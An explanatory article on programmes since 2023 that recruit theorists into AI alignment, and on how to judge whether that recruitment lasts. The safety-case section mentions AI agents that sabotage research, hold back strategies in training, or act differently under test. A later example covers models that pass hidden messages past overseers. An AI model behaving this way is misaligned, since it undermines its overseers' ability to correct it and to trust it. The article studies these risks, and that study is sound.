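# Workshops, grant calls, prizes and fellowships used to bring theorists into AI alignment since 2023

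## Why alignment researchers went looking for theorists

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, funds research on it. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into the questions of how to prevent an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions it may attempt, and how to design a system that does not attempt them.

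Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, change something and test again. Theorists mainly produce definitions, theorems and mathematical models. They include theoretical computer scientists, cryptographers, learning theorists, mathematicians and economic theorists, and until about 2022 very few of them worked on alignment. Since 2023, institutes, foundations, companies and governments have tried to bring more of them into the field with workshops, grant calls, prizes, fellowships and new institutes.

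This effort stems from a worry about the standard way of training a chatbot, in which human raters give its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and the developer trains the model towards the answers they liked. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that this works pretty well for current models but predicts that it will not scale to superhuman ones, because people will not be able to supervise them reliably. A rater can tell whether a model has summarised a news article correctly, but would find it much harder to check two weeks' worth of machine-learning research, especially if the system that did the research had a reason to fake a result. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

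### Three fields and a question for each

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs and what a weak checker can verify about a stronger party's claims. Checking a completed sudoku is quick, but finding the solution can be slow, and complexity theorists conjecture that for some problems this gap grows exponentially with size. They have also proved that a checker can verify much more if it can ask questions. The theorem IP=PSPACE shows that a checker with modest computing power can question an all-powerful prover it does not trust and confirm answers that it almost certainly could not have found alone. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks the corresponding questions about alignment, namely when a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system, when that is provably impossible, and how large the errors can get.

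Learning theory studies what one can guarantee about a system that learns from examples. Training data fix a model's behaviour on a narrow slice of possible inputs, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that infinitely many functions agree on that slice and differ elsewhere. The data alone don't determine which of them the model learns. Two models may behave equally well in every test, one because it has learned the intended behaviour and the other because it recognises that it is being tested. The classic theorems of the 1980s cover new examples from the same source as the training data, and they guarantee little about a model in situations unlike its training.

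Mechanism design, the part of economic theory that designs rules under which self-interested parties produce a wanted outcome, comes closest to alignment in a theorem that the economist Gabriel Carroll published in 2015. An employer hires an agent, knows some of the things the agent can do but not all of them, and wants the contract with the best worst case. Carroll proved that the employer should pay a fixed share of output. Part of the reason fits in a few lines. Say the employer knows of one action with expected output $y_0$ and cost $c_0$ to the agent, and pays a share $a$. If the agent prefers some unknown action with expected output $y$, it must earn at least as much that way, so $ay \geq ay_0 - c_0$. The employer keeps $(1-a)y$, which is then at least $(1-a)(y_0 - c_0/a)$, whatever the agent turns out to be able to do. (That no other kind of contract does better takes more work.)

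The theorem, however, assumes that no action open to the agent can severely harm the employer. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* gives corporate sabotage as an example of an action that Carroll's result rules out but that shouldn't be ruled out for an AI agent. The problem is then to set rules for an agent whose options are unknown and might be ruinous, when restrictions that lower the risk also make the agent less useful. UK AISI describes a project in which Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are now working on questions of this kind.

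### The case for theory

The argument that theory could do something for alignment that experiments cannot runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers will train systems whose work people cannot reliably judge.
2. Good test results on today's models are weak evidence about those systems.
3. A proof about a training method does not depend on which models exist to test, only on assumptions that its author has to write down.
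4. So a proof, where one can get it, could give grounds for confidence before anyone builds the system.

The alignment team of UK AISI made this case most clearly in its 2025 agenda, where it writes that "pure empirics based on current models may be too weak for sufficient safety". Part of the trouble is that nobody can yet test oversight methods on a system far stronger than its overseers. Researchers can instead have non-experts supervise a model on tasks that an expert can check afterwards. The team warns that oversight methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can check easily, so these experiments could miss the failures researchers are looking for. The team is raising a concern more than reporting a finding.

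At the other extreme, complete formal verification of a neural network may be too hard. The team therefore aims for something in between, which it calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a system will meet some specification if its training process gets enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity).

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked one example through. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the system through debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and then has to defend four claims:

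- training has brought the system close to optimal play in the debate game;
- a system that plays close to optimally makes mistakes on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of questions;
- further training during use keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$;
- a system with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in that setting.

A theorem from complexity theory or game theory would supply the link from good play to few mistakes. It would not show that training reaches good play, because a model might hold back strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to rule this out. Their claim about further training comes from learning theory. If no single decision can add more than $\rho$ to the loss, developers retrain after a delay of $k$ decisions, and the training objective is perfect, then the total loss over $T$ decisions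 stays within the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. A hundredfold increase in decisions therefore raises the bound only tenfold. If one decision can be catastrophic, $\rho$ is enormous and the bound is useless, so Buhl and colleagues put their hypothetical research agent in an offline datacentre, which the company resets after each run.

The exercise identifies assumptions that need more work. Buhl and colleagues name three key ones: that models do not hold back in training, that a debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and that human judgements are reliable enough on the questions put to people. The third is not a mathematical question. They conclude that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument of this kind.

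UK AISI also acknowledges a gap in the mathematics. Learning theory usually gives a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ and treats the failures as random. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a million answers contain about a thousand bad ones, and a capable system with bad intentions might choose which answers are bad.

The plan to recruit outsiders rests on a further premise, that many of the gaps will make well-defined subproblems within existing fields. UK AISI expects this to be true, and plans to find experts who do not work on alignment and pay them to solve these subproblems. The team believes that the number of theorists in alignment could grow tenfold on existing problems alone, since most of the problems do not depend on one another. The safety argument does not establish either claim, because alignment could need theory even if it had no problems that an outsider could pick up in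 a semester.

### The case against

Scott Aaronson raised doubts about what theorists can contribute to alignment at AISI's workshop on 29 October 2025. He is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work in quantum computing, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI. In the written version, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he calls recent progress "almost entirely empirical". Researchers have learned, mostly by trying things out, how to train models on human ratings, break their safeguards and look inside them. After several years he still had no systematic answer to what a theorist can do, only a collection of problems on which theory had helped or plausibly could. His scepticism carries more weight than usual because he wants theory to work and runs a group devoted to it.

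Aaronson's deeper objection is that theorems such as IP=PSPACE start from a mathematical statement that the prover claims is true, and it is unclear how to state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" mathematically. He suspects that this is about 90% of the problem. UK AISI's partial answer is to aim for honesty, because it is relatively easy to be precise about. But the theorems on debate, the method the institute favours, do not define honesty. They show that, under their assumptions, answers are mostly correct, which is a stronger requirement because an honest system can be wrong. The institute lists a formal definition of honesty among its open problems. Its first guess is roughly that no small computation should do much better than chance at telling the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones.

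The history of machine learning does not favour theorists either. In an interview with Filan (2023), Aaronson said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, so that something outside the scientist's own head can show when an idea is wrong. Quantum computing had a theory but hardly any experiments for decades, while deep learning did very well with data and almost no theory. He thought alignment had lacked both for decades, and he was drawn in largely because systems such as GPT-3 had begun to supply data. That is a reason to work on alignment, but it supports doing experiments at least as much as proving theorems.

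Another complaint is that the parts of alignment that can be stated mathematically may be the wrong parts. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that many of the older theoretical problems are either ill-defined or too hard, and that someone has to formalise them without losing their relevance to AI. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes how work on the wrong parts can come to dominate. A researcher who picks a hard problem may make no progress and then quit or lose funding, while one who picks an easy problem has results to show and keeps both motivation and grant. Theorists are probably more exposed to this than experimenters, since a theorem is publishable whether or not its assumptions resemble any real system.

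The two camps agree on a fair amount. UK AISI expects guarantees to be one part of a safety argument, alongside experiments, and Aaronson is still looking for good problems. If they disagree, it is about how many parts of alignment are both precise and still relevant, and there is little evidence on that because so few people have worked on such problems. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a catalogue of research agendas, lists four papers under asymptotic guarantees and about 65 across all nine theory agendas, if no paper appears twice.

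### The field around 2022

Before the recruiting began, AISI did not exist, and theoretical work on alignment came from a few small organisations and independent researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, tried around 2012 to 2014 to present alignment as mathematics and divide it into problems for mathematicians. A participant in the 2026 LessWrong discussion recalls that MIRI later mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley non-profit, was the project of Paul Christiano, who had studied quantum computing before he helped start OpenAI's safety group. ARC also offered prizes for ideas in 2022.

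The laboratories had hired a few theorists, and Aaronson became one of them in June 2022. He reports in *OpenAI!* that the safety researchers he met were keener on complexity theory than he was, and credits this largely to Christiano, his former undergraduate student. The job gave him a salary, expert colleagues and a year to think, but he had to find his own question. A week before he started, he was still looking for a project and had three candidates: a theory of learning where a wrong query might kill the learner, the computational cost of explaining what a neural network does, and the ability of weak agents to verify strong ones.

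### Four obstacles

People who wanted academics in the field had already described what was keeping them out. Much of the argument appears in a March 2022 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post by the pseudonymous PabloAMC (2022), started the debate.

The lack of well-stated problems came up most often. PabloAMC thought this vagueness might be holding back extraordinary researchers who already believed the subject was important. Aaronson had said that he would be drawn in by "an actual potentially-answerable technical question", even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. Steven Byrnes replied to PabloAMC that nobody can wish well-defined problems into existence, and that where the field lacked them, its researchers were still searching for the right way to think. Later in the debate, Jaime Sevilla proposed that the alignment community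 state the problems and academics solve them. Byrnes doubted that academics were better at solving them. He thought that a disproportionate share of the progress on one well-defined problem, working out the internal mechanisms of neural networks, had come from outside universities.

Opinions differed on how much money mattered. PabloAMC did not think it was the issue, and Aaronson wrote that for him it was not mostly about money, but UK AISI's later plan depends on paying outsiders. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that funders can hardly tell whom to support if good work stays hard to evaluate for years. Byrnes expected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AI safety, the university would take the money, let its professors do what they would have done anyway, and mention "AGI safety" in its press releases.

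Mentors were also scarce. PabloAMC acknowledged that the main bottleneck might be a shortage of experienced researchers who could supervise newcomers, and hoped that sharper definitions would let senior academics from other fields fill the gap. Sevilla expected doctoral students to get better supervision at a university than at a non-profit, though mostly on problems irrelevant to alignment. Lukas Gloor noted that the few people who could judge alignment work well were also the busiest, so the shortage slowed grant decisions as well as teaching.

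Career incentives discouraged work on alignment in two ways. Universities reward papers, and Simon Skade argued in the same debate that this pushes researchers towards whatever they can finish on current systems and away from longer, less certain work. Researchers also had their reputations to consider. Aaronson admitted that he had kept his distance from alignment until he could point to GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 in answer to potential critics. A doctoral student, without Aaronson's chair and reputation, has much more to lose by taking up an unfashionable subject.

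By 2026 respectability was less of a barrier, at least among mathematicians, who had watched AI systems prove major theorems. *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, by an academic mathematician, reports that colleagues who had stared incredulously at warnings about AI a year earlier were now asking what they should do, and that there was no good answer. In the replies, another mathematician announced a public collection of problems for such people, which Claude and GPT had generated. It had more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas.

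## What counts as sustained outside research

A grant or a good list of open problems can get a theorist to write about alignment once. The people who run recruitment programmes also want the theorist to carry on after the money stops, or other researchers to take up the result.

The field has no agreed test for whether this has happened. The one used here is home-made, and a case has to meet all three of its conditions:

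1. The author is a theorist who had published no alignment research, and held no alignment job or fellowship, before the programme came along.
2. While doing the work, the author does not work for the body that set the problem or pays for the research, or for an AI company.
3. The work continues. Either the same people publish a second alignment paper at least a year after the first, or somebody who received no money from the programme publishes a paper that builds on it.

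A theorist here is someone whose earlier publications consist mostly of definitions, theorems or models. This excludes some people who clearly came from outside alignment. For example, PIBBSS, which pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy with alignment mentors, helped an assistant professor of law move into alignment. Its *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship lists this among the year's highlights. He wrote about using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, which is legal argument, so his case is weak evidence about how to recruit mathematicians.

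A professor who takes a grant from a government institute and stays at a university still counts as an outsider, but one who joins the institute's staff does not. Staff work on what their employer wants, so even their fifth paper on a subject may show only that the employer is still interested in it.

The test requires a year's gap, an arbitrary length, because one project often produces several papers, such as a conference version, a longer journal version and a student's extension. A second paper can also result simply from a multi-year grant, so passing the test is weaker evidence while the first grant is still running. A follow-up by other people must use or extend the result, not just cite it.

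"Paper" has to be read loosely here, because much alignment research never reaches a journal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who expect human-level AI soon find even writing papers too slow. MATS, a fellowship in which experienced alignment researchers mentor newcomers, surveyed its alumni in 2024 and found that their most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. A forum post therefore counts if it states a result and argues for it in enough detail for a stranger to check, but an announcement of a research agenda does not.

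If a case meets the first two conditions but nothing has followed the first paper, it stays open until that paper is two years old. Theorists can be slow to write up their work, and a year without output from someone with a full teaching load is very weak evidence that they have stopped.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A funder that counts papers can mistake three other outcomes for a new line of research.

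The simplest case is the one-off paper, where a theorist proves something about alignment and then returns to their old field. Others may build on the result years later, but the programme hasn't gained a researcher. When the paper is published, nobody can tell whether the theorist will continue. AI Safety Camp, which forms teams around a research mentor, published a list of what came out of its tenth edition, held from January to April 2025. It reported that one team had a paper under submission and that members of another still met regularly. These are hopeful signs, but they don't measure how much research continued.

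Relabelled work is harder to spot. A researcher reads a call, adds a paragraph about AI to the introduction of a project already under way, and collects the grant. Such a project will probably yield more papers with or without the grant, so the requirement that work continue doesn't exclude it. The newcomer condition does, if one applies it consistently. If an economist's theorem about dishonest bidders in auctions counts as alignment research after the grant, then the economist's older theorems about the same bidders must count too, and the economist was never a newcomer. Old tools are fine so long as the question is new, so a complexity theorist who applies known proof techniques to the training of AI debaters has changed subject.

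Milder pressure of this kind is probably common. After its first fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS reported that fellows' academic and professional incentives could influence the topic, scope and kind of output they chose. The organisers planned to be more careful about accepting people with such incentives. That policy is awkward for programmes that recruit professors, because all professors have these incentives.

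Some theorists leave academia for an alignment organisation. In a funding application, PIBBSS cites as evidence of its success alumni who founded organisations, such as Simplex, or took safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. These moves may well do more for alignment than another paper would, but they don't count as outside research. A programme that is good at preparing people for these jobs might do nothing to establish the subject in universities.

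### Three hard cases

Suppose a cryptographer with no interest in catastrophic risk works on watermarking, which means hiding a statistical signal in a model's text so that someone with the right key can tell that a machine wrote it. This work does not count, because a watermark helps to identify where a text came from but does not make a model do what its developers intend. A funder with a broader idea of AI safety could reasonably disagree. If the same cryptographer used the same mathematics to study whether a model could pass hidden messages to another model without its overseers noticing, the work would count, regardless of motive.

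Simon Marshall has the kind of background recruiters want, but he fails the first two conditions and belongs with the theorists who left academia. He took a doctorate in quantum computing at Leiden, where he worked partly on quantum complexity theory, and he now studies how complexity theory can help with alignment, mainly through debate. He does this as a research scientist on the alignment team of UK AISI, which both sets problems and pays for work on them. He also had earlier experience, from a project during his doctorate on how models encode information and from MATS, where he worked with Beth Barnes on the first round of what became METR's evaluations of the risks from language models. A more relevant case would be a complexity theorist with no such history who extended one of his theorems on a university salary.

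A professor may also write one alignment paper and stop while the students carry on. This passes the test if the students co-authored the first paper and publish another at least a year later, or if they arrive afterwards with other funding and build on it. The test is whether the work continues, whoever does it, and a supervisor who gets three students started in alignment has arguably done more than one who writes three papers. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, may become an example. He spent the summer of 2024 as a PIBBSS fellow working on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some alignment researchers use to study how neural networks develop during training. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year says that he planned to keep collaborating with them and might supervise doctoral students in AI safety. A paper from one of those students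 would be much better evidence than these plans.

### A hypothetical programme of 60 grants

In this invented example, a foundation awards 60 grants of £200,000 to theorists, £12 million in all. Two years later it announces results that look healthy: 54 of the 60 grantees have published, and there are 72 papers, at about £167,000 each.

Four years after the awards, when every first paper is at least two years old, someone goes through the grants one at a time.

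| Grants | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No paper | Fail |
| 14 | The author had published on alignment before the call | Fail: not a newcomer |
| 17 | An existing project continued under a new introduction | Fail: not a newcomer |
| 5 | The author joined the foundation or an AI company and did the work there | Fail: not outside |
| 15 | One paper, then a return to the old field | Fail: did not continue |
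| 3 | A second paper after a year, or a follow-up by people the foundation never paid | Pass |

The foundation has spent £4 million for each sustained line of research. That could still be good value if one of the three turns out to matter, but the announcement of 72 papers did not indicate the cost. The 31 grants to people already doing the work make the paper count especially misleading, because they probably produced the steadiest flow of papers.

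The three successes might have happened without the foundation's money. Suppose it had also followed the 60 best applicants it rejected, and two of them had started lasting work on alignment anyway. The call would then seem to have produced about one additional success, and with numbers this small the true effect could easily be zero.

### Would they have come anyway?

Calls attract people who are already interested. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that interested might well have found their way into alignment without help. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, suggests that MATS may be measuring whom it selects and reporting this as the effect of the programme. The newcomer condition only partly deals with this, because it excludes people with a record in alignment but not someone who had been reading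 about it for two years and was about to start working in it.

The usual remedy is a comparison group. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published one. Yet every programme rejects most of its applicants and could use them as a comparison group, since it has their scores and contact details. Only two of the 17 gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

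She proposes a regression discontinuity design. A programme ranks its applicants by score and admits those above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good, so a jump in their later outcomes at that point estimates the programme's effect. She suggests full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the decision as the main outcome, with publication as a secondary measure. For a theory call, the main outcome could be the third condition of the test.

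The design's weak point is its small samples. Thomas-Walters notes that most cohorts are too small to analyse alone and would have to be pooled. The problem would be worse for theory calls. If there were 15 people on each side of the admission line, and 10% of those admitted and 5% of those refused went on to sustained work, the expected difference would be less than one person. The design also provides little information about the strongest applicants, who are far from the line and may account for most of the value.

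Her audit also raises the question of whether somebody equally good would have filled the role anyway, which a comparison of applicants can't answer. Theorists may be harder to replace than the typical fellow. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, in a field that is short of senior mentors. If that is right, one more junior researcher adds less than a professor who can supervise several.

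Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. That is a fair point, but speed can be compared too. He added that Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Better evidence may therefore exist, but outsiders can't check it.

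Sustained research also takes time to observe. MATS reported that 61% of the scholars in a 2024 extension programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing, which is too soon to show that anyone stayed. In an unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS survey, about 17 of the 20 respondents from three older cohorts reported a publication since the programme, against about 12 of the 33 from the two newest. The groups are tiny and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, but the gap shows how much the date of a count can matter. It doesn't show that the newest fellows are worse, since they had less time to publish. The wait is longer for grants to theorists. If a grant starts in early 2026 and the first paper appears that December, a second paper by the same people cannot count before December 2027.

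### Evaluations that looked for persistence

The most useful example is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned and Arb published in January 2024. Arb traced 101 participants from three past camps and found 21 who had no publications on AI or AI safety beforehand and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that followed from it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

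Arb also surveyed the camp's roughly 249 participants and received 24 replies, four of which called the camp pivotal. If none of the non-respondents changed course, the rate would be 1.6%. Estimates of the share of participants the camp converted therefore range from 1.6% to 21%, depending on the method. Arb settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence, and warned that even people whose involvement clearly increased might not have needed the camp.

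Arb's count is similar to the test, but it required only one later publication, with no minimum gap. Its filter would also be a poor fit for theorists. It would probably exclude a learning theorist who had never thought about alignment, because of their experience in a related field, and theory calls are meant to reach people like that.

Other figures are higher but less informative. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents still worked on alignment, but only 46% of alumni replied, and most of them were early in their careers (one in five had a PhD). *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Chris Clay, puts the share of fellowship alumni now working in AI safety at 80%. Clay calculated this quickly, without formally defining AI safety work, and warned readers to treat it as a rough indication. Wache surveyed participants four months after a retreat, and 36 replied (about 54%). Seven had started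 research collaborations with others from the retreat, and one was working on a topic they would not otherwise have taken up.

PIBBSS fellows are the closest match to the people theory programmes want, since PIBBSS recruits researchers from other disciplines, most of whom now have a doctorate or are close to finishing one. After the 2022 fellowship, the organisers believed they had made a real difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk, but wrote that it was "largely too early to tell" whether such people would commit to alignment in the long run. After the 2023 fellowship, they were pleasantly surprised by the "lasting commitment" they saw among its 18 fellows, but they wrote this less than nine months after it ended. The retrospectives list individual successes but not how many of those 38 people still publish on alignment.

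## Workshops at theory institutes and invited conferences

Workshops last from a day to a week, and some are part of a programme that fills a semester or a year. The organisers choose speakers, provide a venue and often pay for travel, hoping that theorists and alignment researchers will find something to work on together. They rarely fund the research itself. For example, as part of *Large Language Models and Transformers*, the Montreal research consortium IVADO offered researchers at Canadian universities 3,000 Canadian dollars for each workshop they attended in California in spring 2025.

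Some organisers want to bring in people who have never worked on alignment, while others want people who already agree to settle on a common position. The second kind of meeting can't produce a sustained line of research in the sense used here, however good its results, because its participants are not newcomers. The invitation usually makes clear which kind a meeting is.

### The argument for holding them

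Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of UK AISI, made the case for recruiting from other fields in his keynote at the institute's conference in October 2025. Edmund Lau wrote it up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Combined with the usual reasons for holding academic meetings, the argument runs like this:

1. Few people have worked on alignment, and from few angles, so a newcomer with different tools has an unusually good chance of finding something important.
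2. Theorists stay away partly because they do not know which problems matter or how their tools apply.
3. A few days of talks and conversation can fix that, and can introduce them to co-authors.
4. Some of those who attend will carry on afterwards, on salaries they already have.
5. A place at a workshop costs so little that a few such people justify the meeting.

To support the claim about newcomers, Irving estimates that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it in a handful of approaches. He also cites problems in theoretical computer science that looked hopeless until one idea made them easy, and public-key cryptography, which grew out of a few ideas, chiefly that some operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. These examples are all successes, though, and nobody keeps a list of the problems that outsiders tried and failed to solve. Irving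 concedes that there is a real chance none of the bets will succeed, but he thinks evidence of why alignment is hard would still be useful for policy and deployment decisions.

Irving's talk also addressed theorists in their own terms. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which assumptions about computation are true. Irving describes two for alignment. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so safety measures have to hold in the worst case. In "Basinland", training pulls a system towards one of many stable regions of behaviour, and the task is to start close enough to a good one. A cryptographer's habits suit Adversaria, while someone who studies training dynamics probably has more to offer in Basinland. Irving says nobody knows which world we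 are in, and the questions that would settle it may not yet be precise enough.

If the obstacle is that theorists don't know the problems, a good written list would reach many more people than a conference. Irving himself asks for problems written in the language of each discipline, with a note of what each formalisation misses. A meeting works better when a problem is still too vague to write down and someone has to be available to answer questions about it.

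### Evidence from a cancelled conference

It is hard to measure how a meeting affects collaboration, because people who attend differ from people who don't. In late August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice, after participants had made their plans. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) treated the cancellation as a natural experiment. Using data on 17,467 academics, they ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected group.

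The cancellation lowered a person's likelihood of co-authoring an article with another attendee by 16% (18% in the working paper by Campos and colleagues). This is a relative reduction, so a 5% chance would fall to about 4.2%.

Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) reported the study's estimate that political science lost 76 papers because of the hurricane. The meeting normally has close to 3,000 presenters, so that is about one paper for every 40 presenters. At the same rate, a workshop for 80 people would lead to two extra papers. This wouldn't be a reliable forecast, since a few dozen people who spend a week together have more chance to talk than thousands at a convention.

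It gives only a sense of scale, but it suggests that a workshop could be as effective as an ordinary conference and still produce too little work to notice among everything else its participants publish.

Some other findings are more encouraging for recruiters. Collaborations formed among conference attendees were associated with more successful publications, especially when the teams were new or their members worked in different places. Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2017) suggest that conferences help people find better-matched co-authors. Two of the three also studied more than 15,000 conference papers and found that presenting at a conference raises the chance that other academics read the work, according to Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact*.

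The studies are good evidence that meetings create collaborations, but everyone at the cancelled meeting belonged to one discipline, and the studies counted joint papers on any subject. They therefore don't show whether a meeting can persuade a complexity theorist to take up a new subject or stay in it.

### San Francisco in 2023 and its successors

In February 2023, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University held a two-day workshop on alignment in San Francisco for 80 leading machine-learning researchers. The organisers wanted to reach people outside the field, mostly experimenters. Theorists gave only a handful of the 26 talks. Aaronson spoke about cryptographic backdoors in language models, and Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory and AI, described a laboratory for the foundations of cooperative AI. Boaz Barak, a cryptographer and complexity theorist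 at Harvard, argued for concentrating on the medium term, and the mathematician Lionel Levine spoke about the social dynamics of reinforcement learners.

The workshop did not recruit Aaronson, who had started at OpenAI the previous June. Conitzer also arrived with a project under way. He was among the speakers at the *London Alignment Workshop* three years later, so he stayed involved, but this doesn't show that the first workshop recruited him. Barak later took a post at OpenAI while keeping his Harvard chair, so even if the workshop influenced him, his work since then does not count as research outside the AI companies.

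The San Francisco meeting grew into a series, with later workshops in New Orleans, Vienna, the Bay Area and Singapore. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, lists these on its page for the December 2025 meeting, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*. That meeting took place immediately before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. This timing suits experimenters, who are travelling there anyway, better than complexity theorists, whose main conferences are elsewhere. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes short talks at the London meeting on alignment theory, interpretability, evaluation and governance. In one, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind presented a way to detect scheming by setting traps for a model.

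The London workshop, including all conversations at the venue, was off the record by default. This probably helped people speak more frankly, but it also makes later papers harder to trace to conversations there. More than three and a half years after the first workshop, in San Francisco, no known paper by a theorist credits it as a starting point.

### The Simons Institute

Theorists already visit the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, at the University of California, Berkeley, for weeks or months at a time, so a workshop organiser there only has to persuade them to attend something new.

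The Simons Institute's workshop on large language models, held from 14 to 18 August 2023, introduced theorists to the technology more than to alignment. The 24 full-length talks included Paul Christiano of ARC on how to formalise explanations of what a neural network does, and Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, on whether models trained to behave well still do so under attack. Scott Aaronson spoke on watermarking, which is outside alignment as defined here. Most of the other talks were about what the models can do, how they are trained, or what they might reveal about language and the mind.

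The institute followed this with a special year on language models in 2024–25. The organisers included Barak and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and their aims ranged from linguistics and neuroscience to making training cheaper. They listed alignment among the practical issues, next to security, fairness and regulation, so a theorist could have spent the whole year there without working on it. A workshop in October 2024 was titled "Alignment, Trust, Watermarking, and Copyright Issues in LLMs". Class Central's *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future* describes one of the talks, a 24-minute lecture by Dawn Song of Berkeley on the evidence needed for safe AI.

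"Safety-Guaranteed LLMs", held from 14 to 18 April 2025, came much closer to what recruiters want. Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani organised it for the Simons Institute and IVADO, and asked how a superintelligent language model could remain safe. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists 23 talks. Irving asked whether scalable oversight could support asymptotic safety guarantees. The game theorist Georgios Piliouras spoke on debate, Goldwasser on what cryptography can contribute, and Jacob Hilton of ARC on estimating the probability of failure from a model's internals. Other speakers presented experiments on monitoring, adversarial training and negotiation between models.

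Most of the theorists on that list were not newcomers. Irving and Piliouras had published on debate together, and Goldwasser had co-written a 2022 paper on hiding undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models. Any new recruits would have been in the audience, but IVADO limited its travel grants to active researchers in language processing, language models or a related field, with priority for doctoral students, postdocs and others early in their careers.

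A month later, IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reported that IVADO had sponsored 32 professors and students from across Canada. If each received the full grant, the total was 96,000 Canadian dollars, or roughly £50,000, a quarter of one grant in the invented programme of the previous section. That excludes the institute's costs and about 160 working days of the delegates' time. The report describes lively discussions, new bridges between cryptography and AI safety, and a talk that protesters interrupted to demand an end to all AI development. It names no paper or collaboration, as would be expected after only a month. A search for papers that credit the special year also found none, but one search is weak evidence, because authors usually thank an institute in the acknowledgements, which searches of titles and abstracts don't cover.

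IVADO could learn more by asking the 32 grant recipients what they did next. It funded eligible applicants first come, first served, so those who qualified but applied too late would be a good comparison group. The survey would cost almost nothing, though the sample would be tiny.

### Meetings of people who already agreed

On 19 April 2024, FAR.AI held a one-day meeting in Berkeley on quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems as an alternative to building a system and testing it afterwards. According to *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, the meeting gathered leading scientists who "had independently converged" on this family of approaches. They produced a position paper that set out common principles, benefits, difficulties and directions for research. A monthly seminar series runs under the same name, according to the online discussion group *Guaranteed Safe AI*.

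This seems to have worked rather well as a way to launch a research programme. It is weak evidence about recruitment, because the participants already held their view before they were invited, and a position paper is closer to an announced agenda than to a result that outsiders can check.

The most dependable product of these meetings is a written report, since the organisers can write it without waiting for anyone's research to succeed. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop on policy and technology that Google hosted in October 2023, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop. Such reports can be useful to funders, but they don't show that any participant changed research field.

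### UK AISI's conference in London

In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), UK AISI explicitly welcomed newcomers to a conference in London from 29 to 31 October 2025, with some help towards travel. Irving wrote that a core theme was to increase the number of experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, other areas of theory and software verification who work on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". He posted the invitation on a discussion site for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, where most readers had probably never considered working on alignment. One reader replied, "Curious. Why complexity theory?", and Irving sent links to the research agenda.

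The conference was by invitation only, and the organisers allocated places by how well applicants fitted the programme. This left room for newcomers as well as people the institute already knew, including two of the speakers whose talks are public.

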